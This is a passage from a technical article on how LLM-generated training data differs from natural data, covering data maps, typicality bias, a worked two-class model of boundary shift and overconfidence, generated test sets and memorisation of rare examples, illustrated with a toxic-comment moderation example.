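They also recorded correctness, the share of epochs in which the student's most probable label matched the given label. The table shows the results for three comments labelled "toxic", using invented probabilities.

| Comment | Probability of "toxic", epochs 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 0.90, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1 |
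| Hostile joke | 0.30, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Harmless comment with the wrong label | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0 |

Swayamdipta and colleagues would call the insult easy to learn, the joke ambiguous and the mislabelled comment hard to learn. When they plotted confidence against variability for four large datasets, most examples were easy to learn, and the rest formed a curve through the ambiguous region to the hard-to-learn one. Part of the curve's shape follows from arithmetic, because probabilities with an average of μ cannot have a standard deviation above √(μ(1 − μ)), which is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.22 at 0.95. Two datasets can therefore have the same curve and still differ in how many examples lie on each part of it.

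"Ambiguous" here describes the student's behaviour and doesn't mean that people disagree about the label. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked this on part of SNLI, where five people had labelled each sentence pair. Agreement between people was high where the student's confidence was high, and once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. Low confidence is therefore a better sign of a borderline example than high variability.

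Low confidence can also mean that the label is wrong. The researchers flipped the labels of 1 percent of the examples in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank common-sense puzzles, choosing only examples that had been easy. After retraining, confidence on the flipped examples was much lower. The researchers then used a simple classifier based on confidence to flag suspicious examples in the original data. Two of them relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. Of the flagged examples, 67 percent were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13 percent of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, the figures were 76 and 4 percent.

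The map also helped to choose training examples. On WinoGrande, training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave 78.7 percent accuracy, compared with 73.3 for a random third, 69.4 for the third with the highest confidence and 79.7 for the full set. On a separately collected test, the most ambiguous third gave 87.6 percent and the full set 86.0. But when the researchers kept only the most ambiguous 17 percent, the model did no better than chance. It learned once they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones.

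### Comparing two maps

Two numbers are useful for comparing the map of a generated set with that of a natural one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. For two sets of n values, it is

W₁ = the minimum, over all ways of pairing the values, of (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

where yᵢ is the value paired with xᵢ. For a single measure such as confidence, the best pairing matches the two lists in sorted order. For points on a map, the ordinary distance between points replaces |xᵢ − yᵢ|. Cliff's delta compares every value in one set with every value in the other:

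δ = (number of pairs with x > y − number of pairs with x < y) / total number of pairs

Suppose four generated comments have confidences of 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and four natural ones have 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. Matching the two sets in sorted order gives differences of 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and their mean is W₁ = 0.20. The generated value is higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, lower in 3 and equal in 1, so δ = (12 − 3)/16, or about 0.56. The positive sign means that the generated comments are easier.

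Either δ or W₁ can be misleading on its own. If every natural comment had a confidence of 0.90 and every generated one had 0.91, δ would be 1 but W₁ would be only 0.01. If half of the natural comments had 0.3 and half had 0.9, while all the generated ones had 0.6, δ would be 0. The generated set would lack both the easy and the hard comments, but only W₁, at 0.3, would show a difference.

### Six generators on four tasks

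*Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023) had already used data maps to compare human and generated navigation instructions. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, made a much broader comparison. They chose four tasks with human data:

- grading film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive (SST-5)
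- identifying one or more emotions in a tweet
- tagging each word in a sentence with its part of speech
- parsing, which marks the word that each word depends on grammatically

The six open generators were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The basic prompt described the task and gave the average length of the human texts. The example prompt added two human examples, and the difficulty prompt replaced these with two easy, two ambiguous and two hard human examples. The ambiguity prompt used the same kind of examples as the difficulty prompt and added an instruction to write only ambiguous texts.

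Lago and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each generated set, along with texts too similar to the human data. To match the size of the human sets, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as needed. They then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model often used for classification, on each set to draw its map. The table compares the human maps with those of Gemma 27B under the difficulty prompt. It also gives the scores of student models trained on human data and on data from all generators that produced usable output with that prompt.

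| Task | Gemma 27B's map compared with the human one | Score, human data | Score, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Similar easy, ambiguous and hard regions | 58.1 | 37.2 to 43.0 |
| Emotion | No hard examples | 59.0 | 26.4 to 43.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Similar easy, ambiguous and hard regions | 93.0 | 71.9 to 83.9 |
| Parsing | No easy examples | 93.2 | 8.5 to 35.9 |

On sentiment and emotion, most generated sets had a positive Cliff's delta for correctness, which means that students learned their labels more easily than those of the human sets, as we would expect from typicality bias. The deltas for parsing were strongly negative, but that is poor evidence that the generated sentences were unusual. One of Gemma 27B's sentences, for example, was an ordinary one about children building a sandcastle on a beach. The generators probably parsed ordinary sentences incorrectly.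 Lago and colleagues had to repair the structure of many parses. The map looked nearly the same when they kept only the parses that had needed no repair, but a parse with a valid structure can still be wrong.

Data with a map similar to the human data's could still train a less accurate student. On the sentiment dataset SST-5, Gemma 27B's map resembled the human one, but the student trained on its data scored 41.6 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the student trained on human data. The other generators did no better overall. Accuracy ranged from 38.3 to 43.0 percent for the four whose data the researchers also used in their selection experiments. A map shows how easily a student learns a dataset, but not whether what it learned applies to other data. On a separate test of Yelp reviews, the gap was smaller, with the student trained on Gemma 27B's data scoring 53.9 percent and the one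 trained on human data 57.1 percent. Some of the gap on SST-5 may therefore come from that dataset's style or the way its examples were graded.

The ambiguity prompt had no consistent effect. On sentiment, variability was higher than with the basic prompt for five of the six generators, with deltas of 0.10 to 0.24, but confidence also rose for four of the six. On emotion, variability fell for two. All the prompts for film reviews, including the basic one, told the generator to avoid generic phrasing and repetitive patterns, so none of the film review sets show what a generator would write without that instruction.

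To check whether the maps depended on RoBERTa, Lago and colleagues redrew them with three other student models. Most examples stayed in roughly the same place, but the changes followed a more regular pattern with generated data than with human data. The researchers take this as a sign that some generated examples suit one type of student better than another. They also repeated the experiments in Spanish and French and found broadly similar behaviour.

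### Selecting examples with the map

Lago and colleagues then trained new students on a third of each set, chosen by position on the map. The table gives accuracy on SST-5 for the human data and four of the generated sets.

| Training examples | Human | Llama | Olmo | Qwen | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 58.1 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 40.4 | 38.3 |
| Random third | 54.2 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
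| Highest confidence | 56.5 | 17.6 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 19.9 |
| Highest correctness | 59.3 | 39.0 | 38.3 | 35.5 | 42.4 |
| Highest variability | 51.6 | 17.6 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |

Training on the third of the human-written examples with the highest confidence worked nearly as well as training on the full set. The same selection did much worse with data from Llama, Qwen and Gemma 12B. The easiest generated reviews may be so similar that a model learns little from them, while the easiest human reviews still vary.

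The lowest scores, however, apparently come from students that learned to give every review the same grade. Neutral reviews make up 17.6 percent of the SST-5 test set, and each student that scored 17.6 there also scored exactly 20.0 on Yelp, where the five ratings are equally common. Training on a random third of Olmo's data had the same result, so training can fail this way without any selection of easy examples.

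Selecting for high correctness worked more reliably. It raised accuracy with Gemma 12B's reviews from 38.3 to 42.4 percent and the emotion score with Qwen's data from 40.8 to 49.0. It excludes examples whose labels the student never learned, and many of those labels may be wrong. Unlike selecting for high confidence, it can keep examples that the student labels correctly by a narrow margin.

Training on the most ambiguous third of the human reviews gave lower accuracy than training on a random third, the opposite of the WinoGrande result. The choice between neighbouring sentiment grades is often a matter of opinion, so many of these reviews may have debatable labels. The hardest human reviews gave much lower accuracies still, 30 to 33 percent. Gemma 12B's hardest reviews gave 38 to 42 percent, about the same as its full set, so hard generated reviews evidently differ in kind from hard human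 ones.

### Other reasons a generated set can look easy

Human labelling errors are one reason a human-written set can have more hard examples without having more atypical ones. If 5 percent of the human labels are wrong and the generator's are all correct, the human map will have more hard examples even if the texts are equally unusual. In one human review that Lago and colleagues used as a hard example, the reviewer writes that the film "is about grief and yet permits laughter". The review is labelled "very positive", but a reader could reasonably choose "positive". Several people should relabel the hard regions of both sets before anyone treats a shortage of hard examples as a shortage of atypical ones.

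Another reason is that Lago and colleagues trained a separate RoBERTa student for each map, so an example's confidence depends on the other examples in its set. A thousand hostile jokes labelled "toxic" would be easy to learn if they all contained the same phrase, much as "swimming in a pool" revealed the label in GPT-4's sentence pairs. A fairer comparison would train one student on natural data and, after each epoch, use it to score generated texts and held-out natural texts.

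A student or an embedding may also react to style instead of content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, language models' revisions moved human essays a long way in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One control is to have the generator lightly rewrite the natural examples before comparing them with its own. Both sets then share its style, so any remaining difference is more likely to be in content. The models in that study often changed an essay's conclusion while editing it, so someone would need to check that each rewritten example still fits its label.

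Removing near-duplicates can hide a skew in what a generator writes. If it keeps writing the same few open insults, the filter deletes most of them and raises the share of everything else. The sets that Lago and colleagues studied may therefore be more varied than the raw output.

The natural sample may be skewed. If a forum's operator collected toxic comments by searching for common insults, the sample would contain few coded slurs, and a generator that wrote none would appear to match it. None of these measures can detect this gap, because they all use the sample as the reference.

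### A protocol for separating atypical from borderline cases

Yuksekgonul and colleagues sort inputs into four groups by whether the input is typical and whether the student is confident. A typical input with low confidence is probably ambiguous, while an atypical one with high confidence may be a mistake. In their experiments, accuracy was lower on atypical inputs than on typical ones with the same confidence, so confidence alone is not enough to identify unusual examples.

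For checking a generated set, human judges are a better guide to borderline cases than a student's confidence, because a student can be confidently wrong about a coded slur. The following procedure combines human judgments with distances from natural data:

1. Draw a random sample of comments from the forum, without searching for keywords, and divide it into a reference half and a comparison half. Take as many generated comments as there are in the comparison half, before any filtering.
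2. Mix the generated comments with the comparison half and hide where each one came from. Have five people who know the forum label every comment independently. Explain any slang or code that only some of them recognise, and let them vote again.
3. Call a comment borderline if fewer than four of the five agree. Set aside texts that make no sense or fit no label, and report how many came from each source.
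4. For every other comment, measure the distance to the nearest few reference comments with the label that most judges chose. Call it atypical if it is further away than 90 percent of the comparison half.
5. Count the comments in each of the four groups that result. Repeat the distance measurements with a second embedding model and with lightly rewritten natural comments, to check for effects of style.

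A comment with a coded slur can end up in the clear but atypical group even if the embedding model doesn't capture the coded meaning, because the judges label the comment "toxic" and it lies far from most toxic comments in the reference half. The table shows invented results, in percent, for the forum and for comments from two prompts.

| Group | Forum | Basic prompt | Prompt asking for variety |
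|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and typical | 81 | 93 | 72 |
| Clear but atypical | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Borderline and typical | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Borderline and atypical | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The basic prompt produces too few atypical comments and too few borderline ones. The prompt asking for variety produces three times as many clear but atypical comments as the forum has, but only half as many borderline ones. Measuring distance alone would show that 25 percent of the variety prompt's comments are atypical, compared with 10 percent on the forum, but would not reveal the shortage of borderline ones.

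Two samples of natural data also differ by chance, so the operator needs a baseline. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compared the average position of people's and models' answers to word analogies in an embedding. Two random groups of people had a similarity of 0.898, while people and the closest model, GPT-5-mini, had a similarity of 0.825. Without the baseline, 0.825 might look like a good match. On the forum, the operator could likewise divide the natural sample at random many times and see how much the four percentages vary.

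The samples must also be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 1,000 comments in each set, a drop in the share of an unusual type from 5 to 2.5 percent is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 200 in each set, the same drop is little more than one standard error. If five judges each label every comment, the two larger sets require 10,000 first-round judgments.

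## How missing cases change the boundary a student learns

A model with two classes and one feature is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how atypical and borderline comments missing from a generated set affect the student. Counting the missing comments doesn't show this effect. The model is only an illustration, because real generators don't sharpen every class by the same exponent and real students use far more than one feature.

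Suppose every comment has a friendliness score x. Toxic comments centre on a low score and acceptable ones on a higher score, each class follows a normal distribution, and the two classes are equally common. With enough training examples, a flexible student learns the log-odds that a comment is toxic:

L(x) = log [p(x | toxic) / p(x | acceptable)]

Here log is the natural logarithm. The student labels a comment toxic when L is above zero, so its boundary is the score at which the two densities are equal.

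### Equal spread

A normal density with mean μ and variance σ² is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²). Sharpening by γ gives

p(x)^γ ∝ exp(−γ(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

This is another normal density with the same mean and a variance of σ²/γ. If both classes have the same variance, their normalising constants cancel, and the natural log-odds are

L(x) = [(x − μ_acceptable)² − (x − μ_toxic)²] / 2σ²

Replacing σ² with σ²/γ turns the log-odds L(x) into γL(x). Both are zero at the midpoint between the two means, so the boundary doesn't move, but everywhere else the student's log-odds are γ times the correct value.

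If 70 percent of natural comments at a given score are toxic, the odds are 7 to 3. At γ = 2, the student learns odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. At γ = 4, it learns odds of 2,401 to 81, a probability of 0.97.

Accuracy and ranking measures do not reveal this overconfidence, because every comment keeps its predicted label and its rank. The overconfidence matters when the operator uses the scores themselves, for example by automatically removing comments that score at least 0.95 and sending less certain ones to a moderator. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, but at γ = 4 the student gives that score when the true odds are only the fourth root of 19, about 2.1 to 1. The software would therefore remove comments with a true probability of 0.68 without anyone reading them.

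Since the boundary can stay in place, clear examples may be enough to train an accurate student. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) analyse a related case, where an accurate filter keeps a fixed fraction of a large training set for a linear classifier. Keeping the examples furthest from the boundary gives the lowest error if the rule that labelled the training data is somewhat wrong, but keeping the closest ones is best if the rule is nearly perfect. They measure classification error, so their results would not show whether the classifier is overconfident.

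### Unequal spread

Acceptable comments cover every topic on the forum, so they may well vary more than toxic ones. Suppose toxic comments follow N(0, 1) and acceptable ones N(4, 4), where the second number is the variance. The densities are equal where

x²/2 = (x − 4)²/8 + log 2

The log 2 is there because the acceptable class has twice the standard deviation and so a peak half as high. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

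3x² + 8x − 16 − 8 log 2 = 0

which has a solution at x ≈ 1.66. Sharpening multiplies both squared terms in the first equation by γ. It leaves log 2 alone, because one class is still twice as spread out as the other. The new boundary solves

3x² + 8x − 16 − (8 log 2)/γ = 0

and lies at 1.50 for γ = 2 and 1.42 for γ = 4. However large γ becomes, the boundary never falls below 1.33. (Each equation also has a solution below −4, where there are almost no comments.)

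The boundary moves towards the narrower class, so the student labels more toxic comments as acceptable. At γ = 4, the share of natural toxic comments that it misses rises from 4.8 to 7.8 percent, while the share of acceptable comments that it flags falls from 12.1 to 9.8 percent. These changes nearly cancel, so the total error rises only from 8.5 to 8.8 percent. The student also underestimates how likely some comments near the boundary are to be toxic. A natural comment at 1.66 is equally likely to be toxic or acceptable, but the student gives it a 0.11 probability of being toxic.

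The boundary can also move when the natural classes have equal spread, if the generator narrows one more than the other. For N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), the natural boundary is at 2. Sharpening only the toxic comments at γ = 4 produces N(0, ¼) and N(4, 1), the same training data as the previous example at γ = 4. The student therefore learns the same boundary, 1.42, and misses 7.8 percent of toxic comments instead of 2.3 percent.

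### A missing subtype

Sharpening a normal distribution thins its tails without emptying them, but a sampling cutoff can remove coded slurs altogether. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk analyse the two cases separately in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026). They assume that an input has the same label probabilities in natural and generated data. Their results therefore apply to missing subtypes but not to the overconfidence described above, where a comment's probability of being toxic was 0.70 in natural data and 0.97 in generated data.

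If generated data contain every kind of natural example, and none is too heavily underrepresented, a student provably still improves with more data at a similar rate. However, errors on underrepresented subtypes lower accuracy more in use than in training. If coded slurs make up 0.5 percent of the generated toxic comments and 5 percent of the forum's, a student that gets them all wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy on the generated toxic comments and five points on the forum's.

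If the generated data leaves out a subtype, such as coded slurs, no amount of that data can determine how a student will label the subtype. Two sufficiently flexible students can give the same label to every generated comment but different labels to every coded slur. Odunlami and colleagues point out that a student's labels for the slurs then depend on its architecture, starting weights and training algorithm.

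They recover a guarantee by limiting how fast log-odds can change. Let f be the student's log-odds and f* the true ones, and suppose that they change by at most K and K* per unit of distance between inputs. Around each generated example x that the student labels correctly, draw a ball of radius

r(x) = min(|f(x)| / K, |f*(x)| / K*)

Neither function can change sign inside the ball, so the student's label remains the best one there. The student's error on natural data therefore exceeds the lowest possible error by at most the share of natural examples that lie outside all the balls. If both log-odds are 4 at an open insult and neither changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, the insult's label is the best one for everything within a distance of 2, and the student assigns it. Overconfidence does not enlarge the ball, because multiplying the student's log-odds by γ also multiplies K by γ.

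The reach is short for a forum's private code words. Replacing one word with "tourists" can turn a harmless sentence into a slur, so the true log-odds change a lot over a small distance, and K* is large.

The distance between generated and natural examples is also a poor guide to whether a student will fail. In a test with artificial data, Odunlami and colleagues gradually moved the generated examples away from the natural ones. Moving them across the true boundary removed one class from the training set, and the error jumped almost at once to the level of random guessing. When the examples moved along the boundary instead, the median error stayed well below that level even after they no longer overlapped with the natural ones, although individual runs varied widely. A missing subtype does less damage if the rule that separates the remaining examples also applies to it.

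*Human Texts Are Outliers* describes a similar fault in detectors of machine-generated text. A detector trained on a limited sample of human writing learns a brittle boundary, and it can mislabel human texts unlike that sample as machine-generated.

### What a pretrained student can recover

Most students are themselves language models that have already learned from a large amount of text. Training on the generated set mainly connects labels with features that the model already computes. Suppose it computes two, hostile meaning (h) and rude wording (r). Every generated toxic comment is an open insult with h = 1 and r = 1, and every acceptable comment has h = 0 and r = 0. The student learns

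log-odds of toxic = −4 + a·h + b·r

If training raises the log-odds of open insults to 4, then a and b must add up to 8, but the generated data don't determine how they split that total. The table shows the probability of "toxic" under two possible splits.

| Weights | Open insult | Coded slur, hostility detected (h = 1, r = 0) | Coded slur, hostility not detected (h = 0, r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
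| a = 6, b = 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| a = 2, b = 6 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The two students give the same results on the generated set, but only the first correctly classifies the missing subtype. Training that starts from small weights tends to make a student rely more on the feature that varies more strongly inside the pretrained model. A student is therefore more likely to end up like the first if its pretraining made hostile meaning prominent.

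Neither student recognises a slur whose hostility the pretrained model can't detect. The pretraining text probably included widely used codes and people's reactions to them, but probably not a private code like "tourists". The acceptable comments can make this worse, because if the generator wrote many harmless ones about tourism, the student has direct evidence that the word belongs in the acceptable class.

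This account of pretrained students is based on reasoning from a simple model. A researcher could test it by removing one subtype from a natural training set, training several pretrained students on the rest, and comparing their errors on that subtype with those of students trained on the full set. Repeating the comparison with a widely known code and a local one would show how much pretraining contributes.

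### Test sets from the same generator

Developers often hold back part of a dataset for testing. If a language model wrote the whole dataset, the test examples have the same skew as the training examples, so the test cannot reveal these faults.

For two classes with a standard deviation of 1 and means two units apart, the best possible student labels 84 percent of natural comments correctly. Sharpening at γ = 4 halves the standard deviation, so the same student labels 98 percent of generated test comments correctly. Its scores also look perfectly calibrated on the generated comments, because 97 percent of those it scores at 0.97 are labeled "toxic". However, only 70 percent of natural comments with the same friendliness score are toxic.

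In the example with unequal spread, a developer who used a generated test set to choose between two students would pick the one with the worse boundary. At γ = 4, the shifted boundary of 1.42 has an error of 0.36 percent on generated comments, compared with 0.50 percent for the natural boundary of 1.66. On natural comments, the shifted boundary has the higher error, at 8.8 percent compared with 8.5 percent.

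A missing subtype is missing from the test as well, so a student could get every coded slur wrong without losing a point.

Odunlami and colleagues built an extreme case with images. They took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, had a model describe each one, and used the descriptions to generate 32,200 matching images with four image generators. They trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. Its error rate was 99.25 percent on photographs and at most 0.5 percent on generated images. They acknowledge that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier, but this one would look excellent if it were tested only on generated images.

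Across 90 architectures trained on generated images in the normal way, errors on generated images and photographs rose and fell together. For the best of the four generators, the error on generated images accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the error on photographs. A generated test can therefore help to rank quite different students, even if it understates their errors. But these generated images were copies of individual photographs, so they should preserve much of the originals' variety, whereas a generator that writes toxic comments from a category name has no originals to copy.

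Related evidence comes from language models taking tests they wrote. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that translation tests written by a model favoured that model, even when the prompts controlled for diversity. When models wrote the test and also graded the answers, each ranked itself first. More varied source texts reduced the bias only partly. *Silencer* (2025) measured average advantages of 0.103 and 0.058 on two tasks for models answering questions they had generated. These figures don't carry over to a student, which is a different model from its generator, but the student learns from text with the same patterns.

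### Rare examples in natural data

A natural training set also misses some subtypes because it is finite. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, modelled this case to explain why successful classifiers fit even the strangest examples in their training data. In his model, each class is a mixture of many subtypes whose frequencies have a long tail, so rare subtypes together make up a substantial share of the data. A student can't reliably label a subtype until it has trained on at least one example of it. For subtypes it hasn't trained on, the best strategy is to choose the most likely label given its prior knowledge.

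Some subtypes appear exactly once in a sample of n examples. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × expected number of these single examples that the student mislabels

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is a subtype's frequency and E averages over all the frequencies that subtypes might have. τ₁ is the average frequency of a subtype that appears once in the sample. For 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies fall in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, it is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subtype. Failing to fit the single examples would add about 7 percentage points of error. The lowest possible error in this setting, with ten equally common classes, is about 15 percent.

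When a subtype has only one training example, it may be common enough to matter or may practically never recur. The student can't distinguish these cases, so it has to memorise both kinds of example to benefit from those of the common subtypes. Memorising a single example is worthwhile even if it is mislabelled, as long as its label was more likely to be right than wrong.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this on image datasets in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They called a label memorised if the classifier got it right only when the example was in the training set. Some memorised examples were outliers or mislabelled, while others were correctly labelled but atypical. Removing all of them lowered accuracy significantly, and many had a visually similar counterpart in the test set that the classifier got wrong without them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through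 Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps with new combinations of their features. If so, leaving out a subtype would also affect examples outside it. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it remains unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

Typicality bias can leave rare subtypes out of the training data, so the student never gets to memorise them. A subtype with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of being absent from 3,000 natural examples. If the generator makes it ten times rarer, that chance rises to 74 percent. Generating 30,000 examples brings it back to 5 percent, unless a cutoff prevents the generator from producing the subtype at all.

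Feldman's results assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, which typicality bias prevents. In natural data, an example that appears only once probably belongs to a rare subtype. In generated data, it might be the only instance of a slur that the forum's users write every day, in which case memorising it helps far more than τ₁ suggests. It might also be an invention, like the white Scotch fir, that there is no benefit in memorising.

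### Variable examples in human learning

People also have to decide how far a category extends beyond the examples they have seen. *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* (Stewart and Chater, 2002) compares two psychological theories of how they do it. In exemplar models, people put a new item in the category whose remembered examples it resembles most. In distributional models, they estimate each category's average and spread and choose the category more likely to have produced the item. If an item is halfway between the nearest examples of a narrow and a wide category, exemplar models predict that people will choose the narrow one, because its members are mostly closer to the item, while distributional models usually predict the wide one.

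Sixty-four students learned two categories of circles that differed only in the position of a dot on the edge. Each category had eight examples, with a standard deviation of 11 degrees in the narrow category and 28 degrees in the wide one. Students who saw the circles one at a time usually put a circle halfway between the categories in the narrow one. Seeing the circles all together produced no clear preference by itself, but students who were also told that the categories differed in spread chose the wide one more often than chance. Later work also casts doubt on a general human preference for the wide category. Yang and Wu (2014), in *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli*, note that this preference seldom appears with perceptual categories, and most of the 43 participants in *Modeling the Category Variability Effect in an Exemplar-Similarity Framework*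 did not show it.

Students can also be distributional or exemplar-based. The student that moved its boundary from 2 to 1.42 when the generator narrowed only the toxic class was distributional. An exemplar student trained on the same data would move its boundary only to 1.86 if it added up each comment's similarity to the stored examples of each class, with similarity falling off as a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The size of the shift therefore depends on how broadly a student generalises as well as on the generated set.

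More examples of the same kind can also make a category narrower. *Self-organizing maps and generalization* (2018) reproduces two effects from human learning in a simple neural network: more varied examples make learners extend a category further, while more examples within the same range make them extend it less. If larger student models behave similarly, adding thousands of open insults to a training set without coded slurs could make the student classify those slurs as acceptable with higher confidence.

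Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, conclude from a review of many fields that variable examples make learning harder at first but more general in the end. A comparison of small training sets could therefore favour typical examples even if varied ones would work better with more training. For learning categories of sounds, however, *Driving factors of auditory category learning success* (2025) calls the evidence for highly variable training mixed. Variety can also come from seeing a few individual objects from many angles and in many settings, as infants do, rather than from seeing a wide range of subtypes. The machine-learning experiments in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) suggest that this kind of experience speeds up learning about rarer and new objects.

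The comparison between people and student models fails in several ways. The circles had no meaning outside the experiment, whereas a pretrained student brings knowledge of language to every comment. The halfway circle lay between two known categories, while a coded slur may share almost nothing with the toxic examples in the training set. Placing a category's boundary at the edge of its examples is sensible only if those examples are a fair sample. Stewart and Chater could change people's answers with a sentence about the spread of the categories, but a student trained only on labelled comments gets no information about what the generator left out.

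## What students trained on generated examples get right and wrong

The two-class model shows how generated examples could mislead a student. Experiments that train students on generated text and test them on natural data measure how much performance students lose, but rarely show why. Generated data can have the wrong mix of texts, as with typicality bias, or the wrong labels, and both affect a student's score, as do the style and size of the training set.

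### Ten tasks with GPT-3.5

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts per label for ten tasks. One set of prompts contained no examples, and the other included a few natural ones. They trained BERT and RoBERTa students on sets of equal size and tested them on natural data. They ranked the tasks by showing 54 crowd workers pairs of tasks and asking which was more objective. The table lists BERT's macro-F1 in percent, roughly from the most objective task to the most subjective. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

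| Task | Natural data | Generated, no examples | Generated, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Relation between two things | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Emotion in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
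| Financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Without examples in the prompt, the average loss was 5.5 points on the first four tasks and 27.4 on the other six. Examples reduced these losses to 3.9 and 10.8 points.

A shortage of borderline examples would produce this pattern, because subjective tasks have more of them. But crowd workers hardly agreed on sarcasm or humour. Their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.01 for sarcasm and 0.06 for humour. BERT still scored 90 and 97 after training on natural data, so those data must contain clues that the crowd workers did not use. The sarcastic headlines came from a satirical site and the others from an ordinary news site, and a student can learn to tell the two sites' styles apart. A generator that gets no examples from either site is unlikely to reproduce that difference. Some of the largest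 losses may therefore come from peculiarities of the dataset rather than from missing borderline cases.

Results for individual texts provide more direct evidence. Li and colleagues collected several labels for each text in a sample of the test data, then measured accuracy on the texts where agreement exceeded a rising threshold. On eight of the ten tasks, students trained on generated data were more accurate at higher thresholds. The trend was usually weaker for students trained on natural data, which suggests that generated data do extra harm on disputed texts. However, the trend looks smoother than the evidence warrants because each threshold keeps a subset of the texts that passed the previous one. The reference label for a disputed text is also often just the majority's choice.

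The generated texts were also less varied. On average, each was closer to the nearest other text in its set than natural texts were, and the difference was larger for the six subjective tasks. The generated sets may be missing subtypes or merely repeating phrasing, but the results don't show which.

### Marking pupils' answers

Bexte and Zesch (2025), in *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, separated the texts from the labels, at least for a few questions. They had DeepSeek-v2, a model with 15.7 billion parameters, write answers to 84 school science questions. They prompted it for answers matching each of five labels: correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant, and outside the subject. For each question, they trained several small models and tested them on answers from real pupils.

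The best student model trained on pupils' answers reached a macro-F1 of 0.55, but no student model trained on the same number of generated answers scored above 0.30. Always guessing the most common label scored 0.21. DeepSeek-v2 did no better than guessing when it marked the pupils' answers directly, so using it to generate training data still worked better.

For three of the questions, three annotators then marked 250 generated answers each without seeing the requested labels. Only 52 percent of the 750 answers matched their requested label, and only 38 percent of those meant to be correct were correct. Bexte and Zesch retrained the students on the annotators' labels. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the three questions. SBERT, a model that compares sentences, gives each new answer the label of the most similar training answer.

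| Student | About 40 pupils' answers | 40 generated, requested labels | 40 generated, corrected labels | 250 generated, requested labels | 250 generated, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| SBERT, no further training | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| SBERT, fine-tuned | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

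With 40 answers, correcting the labels closed two-thirds of the gap to natural data for the fine-tuned SBERT, but only 22 to 37 percent of it for the other three students. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the texts, although with only three questions, chance could have affected the results considerably. With 250 corrected answers, the fine-tuned SBERT did better than the version trained on 40 natural ones. Relabelling also changed how many answers each label had, which explains some of the jump at 250, but the corrected labels still gave better results when the researchers used equal numbers per label.

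It is far from clear that the remaining fault in the texts is typicality bias. The generated answers were twice as long as the pupils' and had a more varied vocabulary, even on measures that allow for length, but they lacked about 15 percent of the words that pupils used. The annotators also agreed less about the generated answers. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 between pairs of annotators, compared with 0.45 to 0.91 for the pupils' answers. On one question, the three annotators each chose a different label for 41 of the 250 answers.

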